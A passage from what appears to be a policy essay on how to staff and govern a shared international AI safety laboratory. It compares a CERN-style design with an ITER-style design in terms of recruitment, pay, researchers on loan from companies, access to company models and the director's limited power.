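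A shared laboratory might have 150 staff, 100 places for visitors and its own computing centre. The staff would run the machines, keep the models secure and help visitors design experiments. Visitors would come for three months at a time, about 400 a year, and their home institutions would keep paying them. Several companies would give access to their models under one standing agreement, which would set out what the companies could keep from publication.

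*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, repeats a documentary's estimate that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety. This must be too low, since the British institute alone accounts for more than half of that number, but the true figure is probably far below the 3,200 people CLAIRE's hub would need if each gave a quarter of their time. A laboratory of that size could fill its places only by drawing in people from other parts of AI research, which might benefit the field.

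University researchers would be the easiest to attract. Juijn and colleagues attribute much of the movement of academics into companies to computing power that universities cannot match. The laboratory would give researchers some of that power while they kept their university posts, and their universities would share the credit. Doctoral students would come for the same reasons, and companies would probably hire many of them afterwards, as banks and software firms hire CERN's former students.

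Evaluators from nonprofits would come if the laboratory obtained better terms of access than they could negotiate on their own. Each organization now bargains with each company separately, and a company can give one group much more access than another. Companies would find it harder to refuse a body backed by many governments. But if they supplied the laboratory with only finished models, METR's staff would learn more by working inside Anthropic. Evaluators also want their findings to influence decisions, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if companies give those findings little weight.

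Senior safety researchers at the leading companies would have the least reason to visit, because the models they work with would be better than the laboratory's. Some might come for a short project on a question that no company can answer alone, such as whether the same warning signs appear in every company's models.

The permanent staff would be the hardest to recruit. Juijn and colleagues expect that the head of infrastructure would have to come directly from a large technology company, and that few people are qualified. The laboratory would not pay the visitors' salaries, so it could afford to pay its 150 staff well. Paying them €500,000 each would cost €75 million a year.

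### A laboratory on the ITER pattern

In another possible design, companies and states would be members of the laboratory, lend it staff, and contribute models and computing time in kind. Each member would appoint a delegate to the council. The table shows who would probably join under each design.

| Group | CERN pattern | ITER pattern |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Many, for the computing power and the models | Some, if a member state lends them |
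| Safety researchers at leading companies | Few, for short projects they can publish | Few, because their employers lose by lending |
| Researchers at companies further behind | Some, for the contacts | Many, because their employers want the knowledge |
| Staff of evaluation nonprofits | Many, if the access is good | Few, because the companies would help to govern the laboratory |
| Staff of public AI institutes | Some, between their own projects | Many, because governments would want influence |
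| Computing engineers | Only at close to industry pay | Some, on loan as part of a company's contribution |

A loan would strongly appeal to individual researchers. Someone who resigns from an AI company usually forfeits unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over, while someone on loan would normally keep earning them. The laboratory would also avoid the argument about public salaries, because the companies would pay, but incomes within the same team would differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

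Employers would decide which researchers came. Leading companies could meet their obligations by sending people who had just finished a project or who worked mainly on policy. Congress tied promotion in the American armed services to a joint posting, but a similar rule would change this only if governments had power over promotions at private companies.

Lent staff would also face a problem that ITER's engineers do not. An OpenAI researcher assessing an OpenAI model would be judging their own employer, and one assessing an Anthropic model would be seeing a competitor's secrets. Company staff could therefore work together freely only on general methods and public models, for which they need a shared laboratory less. Researchers from universities and governments could examine the secret models, but they would be a minority in a laboratory staffed mainly by people on loan from companies.

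The director would have little power over the contributions. If a company delivered an older model or withdrew access in the middle of an experiment, the director could complain to a council on which that company had a seat. ITER's central staff had the same problem with parts that arrived late or did not fit. A safety researcher whose experiment needs the newest model would lose months in such a dispute, and by then might have a job offer from the company that owns the model.
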